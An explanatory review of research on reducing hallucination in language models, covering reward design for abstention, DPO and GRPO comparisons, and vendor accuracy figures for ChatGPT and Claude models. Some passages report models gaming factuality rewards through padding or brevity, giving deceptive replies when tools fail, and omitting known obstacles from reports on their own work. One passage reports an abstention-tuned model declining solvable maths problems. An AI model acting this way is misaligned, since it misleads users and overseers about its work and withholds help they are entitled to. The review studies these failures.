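Biographies suit these methods unusually well. Wikipedia covers the people in the tests, most claims about them are easy to check, and the model always has to write the same kind of reply. The gains were smaller on medical questions. Lin and colleagues warn that nobody had carefully validated FActScore outside biographies, and FLAME made no clear difference on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions. The tests also used single prompts, so they don't show whether a model stays accurate when a user argues with it.

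A model can also make fewer errors by writing less. In Gu and colleagues' biography tests, incorrect facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. FLAME reports that its model gave less detail about obscure people, which is reasonable if the missing details would have been invented. A user can't tell whether a short biography leaves out guesses or facts the model could have stated reliably.

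Removing false statements makes a reply both more accurate and shorter, so training on these pairs encourages brevity. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that DPO picks up this pattern and produces much shorter answers. For their DPO baseline, they therefore used only pairs whose replies differed in length by no more than about 10%, and dropped any prompt that had no suitable pair. This stops DPO from teaching the model to favor brevity instead of accuracy, but it can also exclude questions on which the model has little reliable information and its most accurate reply is short.

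## Which training method lowers hallucination most?

Reinforcement learning on the model's own replies lowers hallucination most in studies that train the same starting model in several ways, provided the reward penalises false statements and doesn't score "I don't know" as a mistake. DPO helps less, and supervised fine-tuning on reference answers can make the model hallucinate much more. A model that never answers has a hallucination rate of zero, so the comparisons below also include correct answers.

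### Scoring each reply against its group

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO, the classic algorithm for RLHF, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and as Chen and colleagues point out, that network is typically as large as the language model itself. GRPO replaces it with a simple average. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $G$ replies, the reward function scores them, and reply $i$ gets the *advantage*

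$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and "std" is the standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of a reply more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. To keep updates small, the algorithm stops pushing a token once its probability has moved by a set proportion, such as 20%. It usually also includes the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

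If every reply in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When the rewards differ, a larger gap does not always produce larger advantages. In a group of two replies, rewards of 1 and 0 give advantages of 1 and −1, and so do rewards of 0.1 and 0.

### Why abstention needs its own score

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO to train models on factual questions with known answers. The reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The paper compares this with a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

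The paper explains the difference between the binary and three-way rewards with a group of two replies, one that abstains and one that hallucinates. Under the binary reward, both replies score −1, so each has an advantage of 0 and training doesn't favor abstaining over hallucinating. Under the three-way reward, the abstention scores 0 and the hallucination scores −1. Their advantages are then 1 and −1, so the model learns to abstain on this question.

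A group that also contains a correct reply is more complicated. Suppose the model writes four replies: one correct, one abstention and two wrong.

| Reply | Binary reward | Advantage | Three-way reward | Advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | +1 | 1.73 | +1 | 1.51 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Wrong (each) | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

The binary reward penalises abstention as much as a wrong answer. With the three-way reward, abstention has a positive advantage whenever wrong replies outnumber correct ones in the group, but if three replies are correct and one abstains, the abstention's advantage is −1.73. The three-way reward therefore encourages abstention on questions the model usually gets wrong and discourages it on those it usually gets right. Wei and colleagues say that every group with a correct reply penalises abstention, but the table shows that this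 happens only when correct replies outnumber wrong ones.

### One model, six treatments

The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained it on questions from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with accompanying web pages, and tested it on CRAG and three other question sets. In every prompt, they instructed the model to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain, and they used a larger language model to compare the answers with an answer key.

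One of the rival methods was abstention tuning. The researchers sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if all were wrong, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". They then applied ordinary SFT. This method fits the examples to what the model can answer correctly, but measures that ability only once, before training.

The table gives averages over the four tests, as percentages of all questions. Questions that are neither right nor wrong are abstentions.

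| Training | Wrong, no retrieval | Right, no retrieval | Wrong, with retrieval | Right, with retrieval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (prompting only) | 53.1 | 32.1 | 54.1 | 37.7 |
| SFT on reference answers | 75.2 | 24.8 | 58.9 | 41.1 |
| Abstention tuning | 33.5 | 19.9 | 48.8 | 40.1 |
| "RLHF" | 57.8 | 20.7 | 49.6 | 42.9 |
| GRPO with binary reward | 63.3 | 36.7 | 47.7 | 52.2 |
| GRPO with three-way reward (TruthRL) | 20.5 | 31.0 | 18.8 | 44.4 |

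Without retrieval, TruthRL removes about 33 wrong answers per 100 questions and loses only one correct answer. Abstention tuning removes 20 wrong answers but loses 12 correct ones. The binary reward produces the most correct answers, but the model stops abstaining and makes 10 more errors per 100 questions than before.

Retrieved documents alone raised the starting model's accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model also abstained less often, and its hallucination rate rose by a point. LaMDA likewise made more claims after it learned to search. With the documents, TruthRL gave about 7 more correct answers and 35 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the starting model. Training with the binary reward produced accuracy about 8 points higher than TruthRL's, but also 29 more wrong answers per 100 questions.

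SFT did so badly partly because it trained the model to imitate reference answers. When the model was fine-tuned on its own reasoning, using only attempts that ended in a correct answer or a suitable "I don't know", its hallucination rate without retrieval was 56.8% instead of 75.2%. This fits FLAME's finding that models learn better from their own answers than from more accurate ones they couldn't have written. SFT on reference answers also seems to have stopped the model from working through problems. It cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 83.0% to 16.3%.

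### When the lowest rate is the wrong target

On Qwen2.5-7B, the other main model in the study, abstention tuning had the lowest hallucination rate without retrieval, at 11.3% versus 12.9% for TruthRL. But it answered only 9.8% of questions correctly, compared with 18.6% for TruthRL and 22.7% for the starting model, so both methods reduced the share of correct answers.

The abstention-tuned model also declined to answer questions when declining made no sense. On GSM8K, it said it didn't know the answer to 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%. Its error rate of 6.4% was about half of TruthRL's 12.7%, but TruthRL solved 84.6%.

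Wei and colleagues accidentally produced an even more extreme case when they replaced the language model that graded answers during training with a rule-based checker. The hallucination rate on CRAG fell to 3.6%, but the published scores imply that the model answered no question correctly. The checker presumably rejected so many correct answers for their wording that abstaining became the safest choice.

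Changing the reward for abstention moves the balance in a predictable way. With retrieval on CRAG, the results were:

| Reward for abstaining | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removes 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about one correct answer. Raising it from 0 to +0.5 removes only 3.6 more wrong answers, along with 6.1 correct ones. A hospital might still want +0.5, but for general use a reward of 0 looks like the best of the three.

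Whether a model abstains may depend on the prompt. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with an instruction to say "I don't know" in only half of the prompts. When they tested it on unanswerable questions without the instruction, its accuracy was zero. They advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt. TruthRL's tests always included such an instruction, so they don't show how the model would respond without it.

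TruthRL lowered hallucination less in larger models, which hallucinated less to begin with. On CRAG with retrieval, it cut the hallucination rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama from 45.1% to 21.5%, and that of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen from 27.1% to 18.2%. Across the four tests, it cut a 70-billion-parameter Llama's rate from 28.6% to 21.0%. GPT-5 had a rate of 28.3% on the same tests, but answered about 65% of questions correctly, compared with 51% for the trained Llama. Nobody has published a comparison of this kind that starts from a leading commercial model.

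### What the "RLHF" row stands for

Without retrieval, the "RLHF" model hallucinated more than the starting model, but with retrieval it hallucinated slightly less. This isn't enough to conclude that human feedback does little for factual accuracy, or even harms it, because Wei and colleagues only cite the InstructGPT paper for this baseline. They don't describe its reward model, its preference data or who supplied the preferences.

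The missing details matter more because the results differ by test. Without retrieval, the "RLHF" model's hallucination rate fell from 44.5% to 35.3% on CRAG, the source of the training questions, but rose on the other three tests, for example from 49.2% to 60.8% on Natural Questions. A reward model that learned from CRAG and generalised badly would explain this pattern, but other faults might too. The row also shows the effect of an additional round of training on top of Meta's own, so it doesn't compare models with and without human feedback.

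### Fixed pairs and fresh replies

TruthRL also tests more directly whether preference pairs become outdated during training. The researchers built DPO pairs that rank "I don't know" above a wrong answer if the model never gets the question right, and a correct answer above a wrong one otherwise. They trained Llama-3.1-8B once on a fixed set of these pairs, and then repeatedly, generating new pairs from the latest version before each round.

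With retrieval, TruthRL lowered the average hallucination rate to 18.8%, well below what DPO achieved. One round of DPO left the rate at 51.1%, only three points below the starting model's. Repeating DPO with fresh preference pairs brought it down to 31.7% by the third iteration, with 44.3% of answers correct, almost the same as TruthRL's 44.4%. In the fourth iteration the rate rose back to 42.8%. Fresh replies clearly help, but repeated DPO was unstable, and a developer would need a good test set to know when to stop.

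### Rewarding a reply that nothing contradicts

TruthRL requires questions with one known answer. For longer replies, Chen and colleagues introduced the *binary retrieval-augmented reward* (Binary RAR) in October 2025. A reply earns 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 if anything does.

Before training, the researchers collected up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, software picked the eight most relevant passages, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compared the entire reply with them in one pass. Because the model didn't split the reply into claims, this method was two to four times faster than using VeriScore, the claim-by-claim checker, as a reward.

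The researchers trained Qwen3-8B in five ways. For SFT, they used the most factual of eight replies to each prompt. For DPO, they used a pair of replies that were similar in length but differed widely in factuality. The other three methods used GRPO with different rewards: a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10, a reward based on VeriScore, and Binary RAR.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Unsupported claims in long replies (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | Average of ten general tests | AlpacaEval |
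|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 61.6 | 54.7 |
| SFT | 60.9 | 60.2 | 61.2 | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO, overall quality | 65.4 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 55.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 59.6 | 42.2 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 62.2 | 53.9 |

The first column averages the hallucination rates for biographies and a set of prompts about other real-world subjects. The starting rate of 76.2% quoted earlier is for biographies alone. DPO lowered that rate to 66.9%, VeriScore to 51.7% and Binary RAR to 45.8%. On the other set, VeriScore and Binary RAR were nearly equal, at 29.5% and 29.2%.

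Binary RAR's clearest lead over VeriScore is therefore in short answers and in AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the overall quality of replies. Training with the VeriScore reward lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points and made replies more general and less detailed. Under Binary RAR, the number of correct claims per biography hardly changed.

Rewarding overall quality made long replies less accurate. This treatment resembles ordinary preference training more than any other in the study, but an automated judge scored the replies instead of human raters. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1. These results are good evidence against using such a judge alone to improve factual accuracy, but only indirect evidence about human raters.

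Some training details favour Binary RAR in the general-skill results. The researchers planned to stop training if a model lost more than 10% on any general test, so the tests in the table also helped decide when to stop. They gave the VeriScore model about half as many training steps as the others to limit its loss of general skill. The factual results are less exposed to this problem. A different language model graded them, and it checked whether evidence supported each claim, which is stricter than checking whether anything contradicted the reply. An invented detail that the documents neither support nor contradict earns full marks in training but counts as an error in the test.

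### Two binary rewards with opposite effects

TruthRL's binary reward eliminated abstention, while Binary RAR raised it from about 8% to 55% of questions on PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Both rewards have only two values, but TruthRL's scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, and Binary RAR scores it the same as a correct one. For short questions, Wang and colleagues gave it a value in between.

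| Reward | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Confidence above which guessing pays |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TruthRL's binary reward | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| TruthRL's three-way reward | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never pays |

Binary RAR always gives "I don't know" the full reward, so it doesn't itself encourage a model to answer. The penalty for drifting from the starting model is what discourages constant abstention. In the formula for the optimal model, a correct answer and an abstention earn the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and takes probability only from wrong answers. A model that tended to answer before training should therefore still do so afterward.

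A model can't always recognise which of its answers are wrong, so it also withholds some correct ones. On PopQA, correct answers fell from about 20% of questions to 18%, and wrong ones from 71% to 27%. The model could still produce the missing answers. When asked for its best guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training.

The drift penalty can fail when it is too weak. The very short replies mentioned earlier appeared at $\beta=0.001$, and raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented them. The main 8-billion-parameter model used 0.001 without collapsing, so a setting that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

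Wang and colleagues' reward of 0.1 points for abstaining reduced wrong answers from the 7-billion-parameter model MiMo from 61.5% to 27.9% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, while correct answers rose from 36.5% to 45.9%. Expected reward alone would predict little effect, since any guess with more than a 10% chance of success does better than abstaining. GRPO's normalisation is a likely explanation. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation makes a gap of 0.1 count as much as a gap of 1. The model learned to abstain before it learned to answer better, as the hallucination rate fell steeply in the first 40 training steps and accuracy rose mostly afterwards.

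### Padding and brevity

A model can raise a factuality reward without becoming more reliable. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, describes two ways this can happen. If the reward depends on the share of false claims, the model can add true but trivial ones. A reply with 2 false claims out of 10 has an error rate of 20%, and adding ten true statements about the importance of sleep would lower that to 10%. If errors are penalized heavily, the model can also write less.

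An all-or-nothing reward gives the model an especially strong incentive to write short replies. Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true. A reply with 20 claims has a 36% chance of being error-free, and a reply with 5 claims has a 77% chance. The model can therefore more than double its expected reward by making 5 claims instead of 20, without learning which claims are false.

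Wang and colleagues ran into this problem. For long replies, their reward was 1 only if a language model found support for every claim, minus small penalties for bad formatting and thin content. The content penalty was at most 0.2, too small to offset the gain in the example above. They had also removed GRPO's penalty for drift, which had kept Binary RAR's replies informative. Readers can calculate how many supported and unsupported claims MiMo made per reply from the published claim counts and accuracy rates.

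| Test | Supported, before | Supported, after | Unsupported, before | Unsupported, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FACTS Grounding (with a document) | 12.1 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| FActScore biographies | 3.8 | 3.1 | 15.9 | 8.2 |
| LongFact | 19.7 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Dropping claims to remove errors is worthwhile on biographies, where most of the model's claims were false. On FACTS Grounding, the model dropped seven supported claims to remove fewer than two unsupported ones. The share of fully accurate replies rose from 35.0% to 79.4%, but that figure alone overstates the improvement because it doesn't count the lost supported claims.

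The researchers tried two remedies. Rewarding the model for making as many claims as its untrained version restored longer replies, but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests. Asking a language model to pick the more informative of the two versions' replies had little effect on length. The researchers suspect the judge kept picking the trained model's shorter replies because the longer ones contained so many errors.

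Baichuan's developers changed the reward instead. Their software groups claims that mean the same thing, so repeating a fact in other words no longer dilutes the error rate. It also gives each claim a weight meant to reflect its importance. The total reward is

$$R=R_{\text{task}}+\lambda(R_{\text{task}})\,R_{\text{fact}},$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$, between 0 and 1, rates the medical quality of the reply, and $R_{\text{fact}}$ is minus the weighted share of claims that are refuted or uncertain. The factor $\lambda$ is close to 0 when the task score is below 0.75, one half at 0.85, and close to 1 above 0.95. A poor reply therefore can't gain much by becoming shorter and safer, and the model has to be useful before accuracy counts. The weights look less convincing. The software computes them from how closely a claim resembles some sentence in the reply, so a trivial fact with a sentence to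 itself could get a high weight.

The evidence is mixed on whether Binary RAR's all-or-nothing score explains its success. When Chen and colleagues made VeriScore a binary reward with a threshold of 0.5, reply quality still suffered. But a rating from 0 to 10 did worse than Binary RAR's verdict, because the model learned which styles the checker scored highly. Wang and colleagues found that a graded reward, the share of supported claims, gave slightly better claim accuracy than their all-or-nothing version. What the checker tests for and how strongly the penalty limits drift probably matter at least as much as the number of values the reward can take.

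### Correct answers from false reasoning

Rewarding the final answer can also reinforce false claims in the reasoning. Suppose a film's director was born in Lille, but a model reasons that the director was born in Lyon and is therefore French. The final answer is correct and gets full marks, so GRPO reinforces every token of the reply, including the false birthplace.

*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit fact by fact. Software splits the reasoning into facts, records which tokens express each one, and scores each fact from −1 (contradicted by the evidence) to 1 (supported). To estimate how reliable each score is, it removes the most relevant evidence and checks the fact again. If the score barely changes, it probably didn't depend on that evidence. In a trial with three fact-checkers, this test identified the more accurate verdicts.

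The tokens of a fact then receive the advantage

$$\bar A=(1-w)\,A+w\,r\,|A|,$$

where $A$ is the ordinary advantage of the whole reply, $r$ is the fact's score and $w$, between 0 and 1, is the estimated reliability of that score. In a reply with an advantage of 1, a false fact with $r=-0.8$ gets −0.62 if $w$ is 0.9, so training discourages it even though the final answer was right. If $w$ is 0.1, the fact gets 0.82 and training mostly ignores the doubtful verdict.

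The researchers report that the method improved factuality in two 3-billion-parameter models with no loss of general reasoning. However, it may do little about details the model invents outright. If the evidence doesn't mention such a detail, removing the closest passages will hardly change its score, and the software will treat the verdict as unreliable.

### Calibrated long answers

A model asked for a long answer, such as a biography, can usually get some of the facts right, so replying "I don't know" would withhold correct information. *Only Say What You Know* describes a way to keep those facts and drop the rest. The model reasons as before, but labels each step as reliable or unreliable and builds its answer from the reliable ones.

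To create training examples, the researchers used VeriScore to label the steps and GPT-5 to rewrite each answer without the unreliable material. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. They then applied ordinary SFT. They trained smaller models further, with a larger calibrated model guiding them on their own replies, but the table omits that step.

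The study also retrained the same models with the VeriScore and Binary RAR rewards. Each score is VeriScore's $F_1$, which also measures completeness, averaged over five tests.

| Model | Before | GRPO, VeriScore | GRPO, Binary RAR | Calibrated SFT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
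| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Both rewards helped Llama considerably but made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B, the model on which Chen and colleagues had reported large reductions in hallucination. The results don't directly contradict each other, because a model that makes fewer false claims but also fewer claims overall can end with the same $F_1$. In the retest, the researchers also ran the rival methods themselves and may not have found the best settings for them. Still, the retest suggests that much of Binary RAR's benefit on Qwen3-8B disappears when the score also accounts for completeness.

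Calibrated SFT scored highest on all four models, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't always increase hallucination. However, VeriScore both labelled the training examples and graded the results, so the method may have learned some of VeriScore's biases along with the facts. The labels do seem to affect the answers, which grew longer when the researchers randomly changed unreliable labels to reliable ones and shorter when they did the opposite.

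A Qwen3-8B model trained to refuse when it was likely to be wrong scored far lower, at 30.2, because refusing a whole request also withholds the facts the model would have gotten right.

Access to evidence could matter more than any of this training. On biographies, calibrated SFT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 39.9 to 49.7. Giving the model retrieved passages without calibrated SFT raised it to 84.4, and combining the two raised it to 86.5. On a broader set of information-seeking questions, retrieval and calibrated SFT each added about two points, and together they added five.

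## Are deployed assistants more accurate, and why?

When they can search the web, OpenAI's recent assistants make fewer factual errors on everyday questions than the models they replaced. Without search, several leading models still often guess when they don't know the answer. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from fine-tuning, because a new release usually also changes the pre-trained model, the time spent reasoning and the use of search.

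### ChatGPT with browsing

The clearest public measurement comes from OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI gave the models web access and prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, then used a language model, also with web access, to look for major and minor factual errors in the replies. The test compared GPT-5 thinking, which reasons at length before answering, with its predecessor o3, and the faster GPT-5 main with its predecessor GPT-4o. The first three columns of results come from OpenAI's chart. The last is calculated from them, assuming that every claim was counted as either correct or incorrect.

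| Model | Incorrect claims (%) | Replies with a major error (%) | Correct claims per reply | Incorrect claims per reply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 0.6 |

Per 100 replies, GPT-5 thinking made about 78 fewer incorrect claims than o3 and 50 fewer correct ones. The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 main looks much less impressive, with about 38 fewer incorrect claims and 90 fewer correct ones, so part of the improvement may be that the model says less. That isn't necessarily bad, since someone who asks for a date doesn't need several other facts, but OpenAI's headline figure of 44% fewer replies with a major error doesn't measure the loss of correct claims.

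People who independently checked the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Even so, disagreement on a quarter of claims is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%, so the exact error rate is not very reliable. The comparison between the four models is more reliable because the same grader checked them all.

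Later figures can't simply be added to this table. According to AIgazine, a news site that summarised OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, a similar test found these rates for three successive thinking models:

| Model | Incorrect claims (%) | Replies with a major error (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 thinking | 1.1 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.1 thinking | 1.5 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 0.8 | 5.8 |

GPT-5 thinking appears in both tables, but in the second its share of incorrect claims is 75% lower and its share of replies with a major error is 50% higher. The prompts, the grader or the way of counting claims must have changed, or perhaps the model itself did. In the second table, GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so newer releases aren't always more accurate.

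### Conversations that users flagged

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI used a harder test made up of de-identified ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the reported ones. Two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, also improved on their GPT-5.6 counterparts. OpenAI used the test again for its October releases, as described in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

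OpenAI warns that error rates on conversations users flagged for errors are much higher than in ordinary use. A hypothetical example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 5% of questions are hard, and a model gets 60% of those wrong but only 2% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 4.9%, and about 61% of its errors are on hard questions. If users flag every error, hard questions therefore make up about 61% of the flagged conversations. If the same model answers the flagged questions again, it will get about 37.5% of them wrong, compared with 4.9% of all questions.

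This way of choosing conversations can also favour the new model. In the example, a second model with the same overall error rate but different weak spots would do far better on the flagged questions, because they were selected for the first model's mistakes. OpenAI similarly expects older models to do worse on its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) when the attacks were built to defeat those models. How much this affects the comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol depends on which earlier models produced the flagged replies. The test also leaves out errors that users didn't notice, which are likely to be the most persuasive.

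Shorter replies can lower the first measure as well, because they make fewer claims that could be wrong. Neither measure counts correct claims, but OpenAI's health tests give some idea of reply length. On HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions, GPT-6 Sol's replies averaged 977 characters, compared with 1,764 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's length-adjusted score for GPT-6 Sol was 3.8 points lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol because the shorter answers left out details the graders were looking for. Some of GPT-6 Sol's gain on flagged conversations could therefore come from brevity. That explanation doesn't fit Astra, whose health replies were almost exactly as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's and scored 1.3 points higher.

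Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that this earlier release made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations flagged for factual errors. Both are relative reductions, so they don't show how many errors remained.

### A rate that changed twice in two days

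The most quoted figure for Astra comes from a different test. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, checked archived copies of the page and found that Astra's score was 4.2% on the afternoon of the release, 2% a few hours later, and 4.2% again by the following evening. GPT-5.6 Sol's score went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

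OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version and how the test is run. A 2.2-point change is within that range, but it is more than half of Astra's rate and moves the relative reduction from 66% to 79%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that the system card gives "barely any details" about the benchmark and omits even the number of test items.

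The benchmark may not even test facts about the world. OpenAI lists it among the alignment results. The same announcement describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which tests for misleading claims by the model about what it can do. It reports that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its capabilities, which is close to the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 (2.9). If these are the same test, the 4.2% is how often Astra makes false claims about itself, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the model's rate of factual error.

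### Guessing without search

Outside tests of the same generation of models found less favorable results. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6.2 Astra on AA-Omniscience, where models answer difficult questions without search tools. When the model didn't answer correctly at maximum reasoning effort, it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining 59% of the time. In late October, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Google's models had lower rates, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

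These rates measure how willing a model is to guess, so a model with a high rate can still get few questions wrong. For example, if GPT-6.2 Astra answered 80% of the questions correctly, it would get only 12% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon's 4% means it very rarely guesses. The effort settings also differ between models, so small gaps in the ranking are hard to interpret.

GPT-5 thinking did well on ordinary ChatGPT conversations but still guessed nearly every time it lacked the answer. Along with its test on ChatGPT prompts, OpenAI published results on SimpleQA's short factual questions without web access. The first two columns below are OpenAI's figures, and the others are calculated from them.

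| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong, out of attempts (%) | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 | 46 | 100 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | 42 | 89 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 76 | 99 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 54 | 33 |

GPT-5 thinking guessed on 89% of the SimpleQA questions it couldn't answer correctly (last column, the kind of rate Artificial Analysis uses). On ChatGPT prompts with browsing, only 4.5% of its claims were incorrect. The rates differ because SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard and the model had to answer them without looking anything up. In ordinary use, most questions are easier and the model can often search for what it doesn't know.

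The smaller model in the last row guesses far less often than the others, but more than half of the answers it gives are wrong, making them less reliable than GPT-5 thinking's.

Anthropic has also reported progress on its own tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes separate tests for factual hallucinations and for what the card calls input hallucinations. Anthropic also tested whether the model accepts false premises and whether it gives in under pressure. The model had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every measure of honesty. A model could do better than earlier Claude models and still guess often, however. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, still guessed on half of the AA-Omniscience questions it couldn't answer correctly.

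### How much credit does training deserve?

OpenAI doesn't always know why a new model is more or less accurate than the last. Candid.Technology reported that o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions in one of OpenAI's tests, twice the rate of the earlier o1. Because o3 made more claims overall, it made more correct and more incorrect ones, and OpenAI wrote that "more research is needed" to understand the cause.

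Despite this history, an unusually weak baseline doesn't explain GPT-5 thinking's gain over o3 on ChatGPT prompts. On those prompts, o3's share of incorrect claims was almost the same as GPT-4o's, so GPT-5 thinking would have shown about the same gain against either model.

Better use of search can't explain all of the improvement either, because it persisted when OpenAI turned browsing off. On prompts from LongFact and FActScore, GPT-5 thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, both with and without browsing. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 both to browse effectively and to hallucinate less when relying on memory.

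GPT-5 thinking also doesn't seem to have memorised many more facts than o3, at least of the kind that SimpleQA tests, where its share of right answers was just one point higher. Among the smaller models, GPT-5 thinking mini gave slightly fewer right answers than o4-mini and about a third as many wrong ones, and it abstained on 52% of questions instead of 1%. Fine-tuning most plausibly taught it to abstain rather than guess, since pre-training by itself gives a model little reason to do so, but OpenAI didn't test the effect of fine-tuning separately.

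The GPT-5 system card also describes one kind of training in enough detail to compare it with the results. OpenAI gave GPT-5 thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In some tasks the search tool was disabled or returned errors, and in others the user asked about an image that wasn't there. Earlier models had often invented an answer in such cases.

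| Test | o3 | GPT-5 thinking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deceptive replies when browsing tools are broken (%) | 61 | 11 |
| Deceptive replies when the image is missing (%) | 87 | 9 |
| Deceptive replies in coding tasks (%) | 47 | 17 |
| Recall on AbstentionBench (%, higher is better) | 44 | 53 |

AbstentionBench contains questions that are ambiguous, badly posed or impossible to answer, and recall is the share of those that the model declines to answer. The gains were large on the first three tests, which closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, which resembles them less, recall rose by only nine points. This suggests that the training worked, but that much of its effect was limited to situations similar to those it covered.

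OpenAI's later models didn't reliably keep this kind of honesty. In 2026 OpenAI tested whether models admit that a search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it in 77.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%. The gap was only tenfold in an earlier version of the test, so small changes in the set-up matter a lot. OpenAI also ran these tests without its usual instructions to prevent such behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol partly reversed GPT-6 Astra's improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

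Sycophancy was another stated target of training. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward when training GPT-5. On a fixed set of conversations, where a lower score is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5 main 0.052 and GPT-5 thinking 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common from GPT-5 main than from GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The trials are better evidence than the fixed test because the model was answering new conversations. However, the two models differ in more than this reward, so it may not explain the whole drop.

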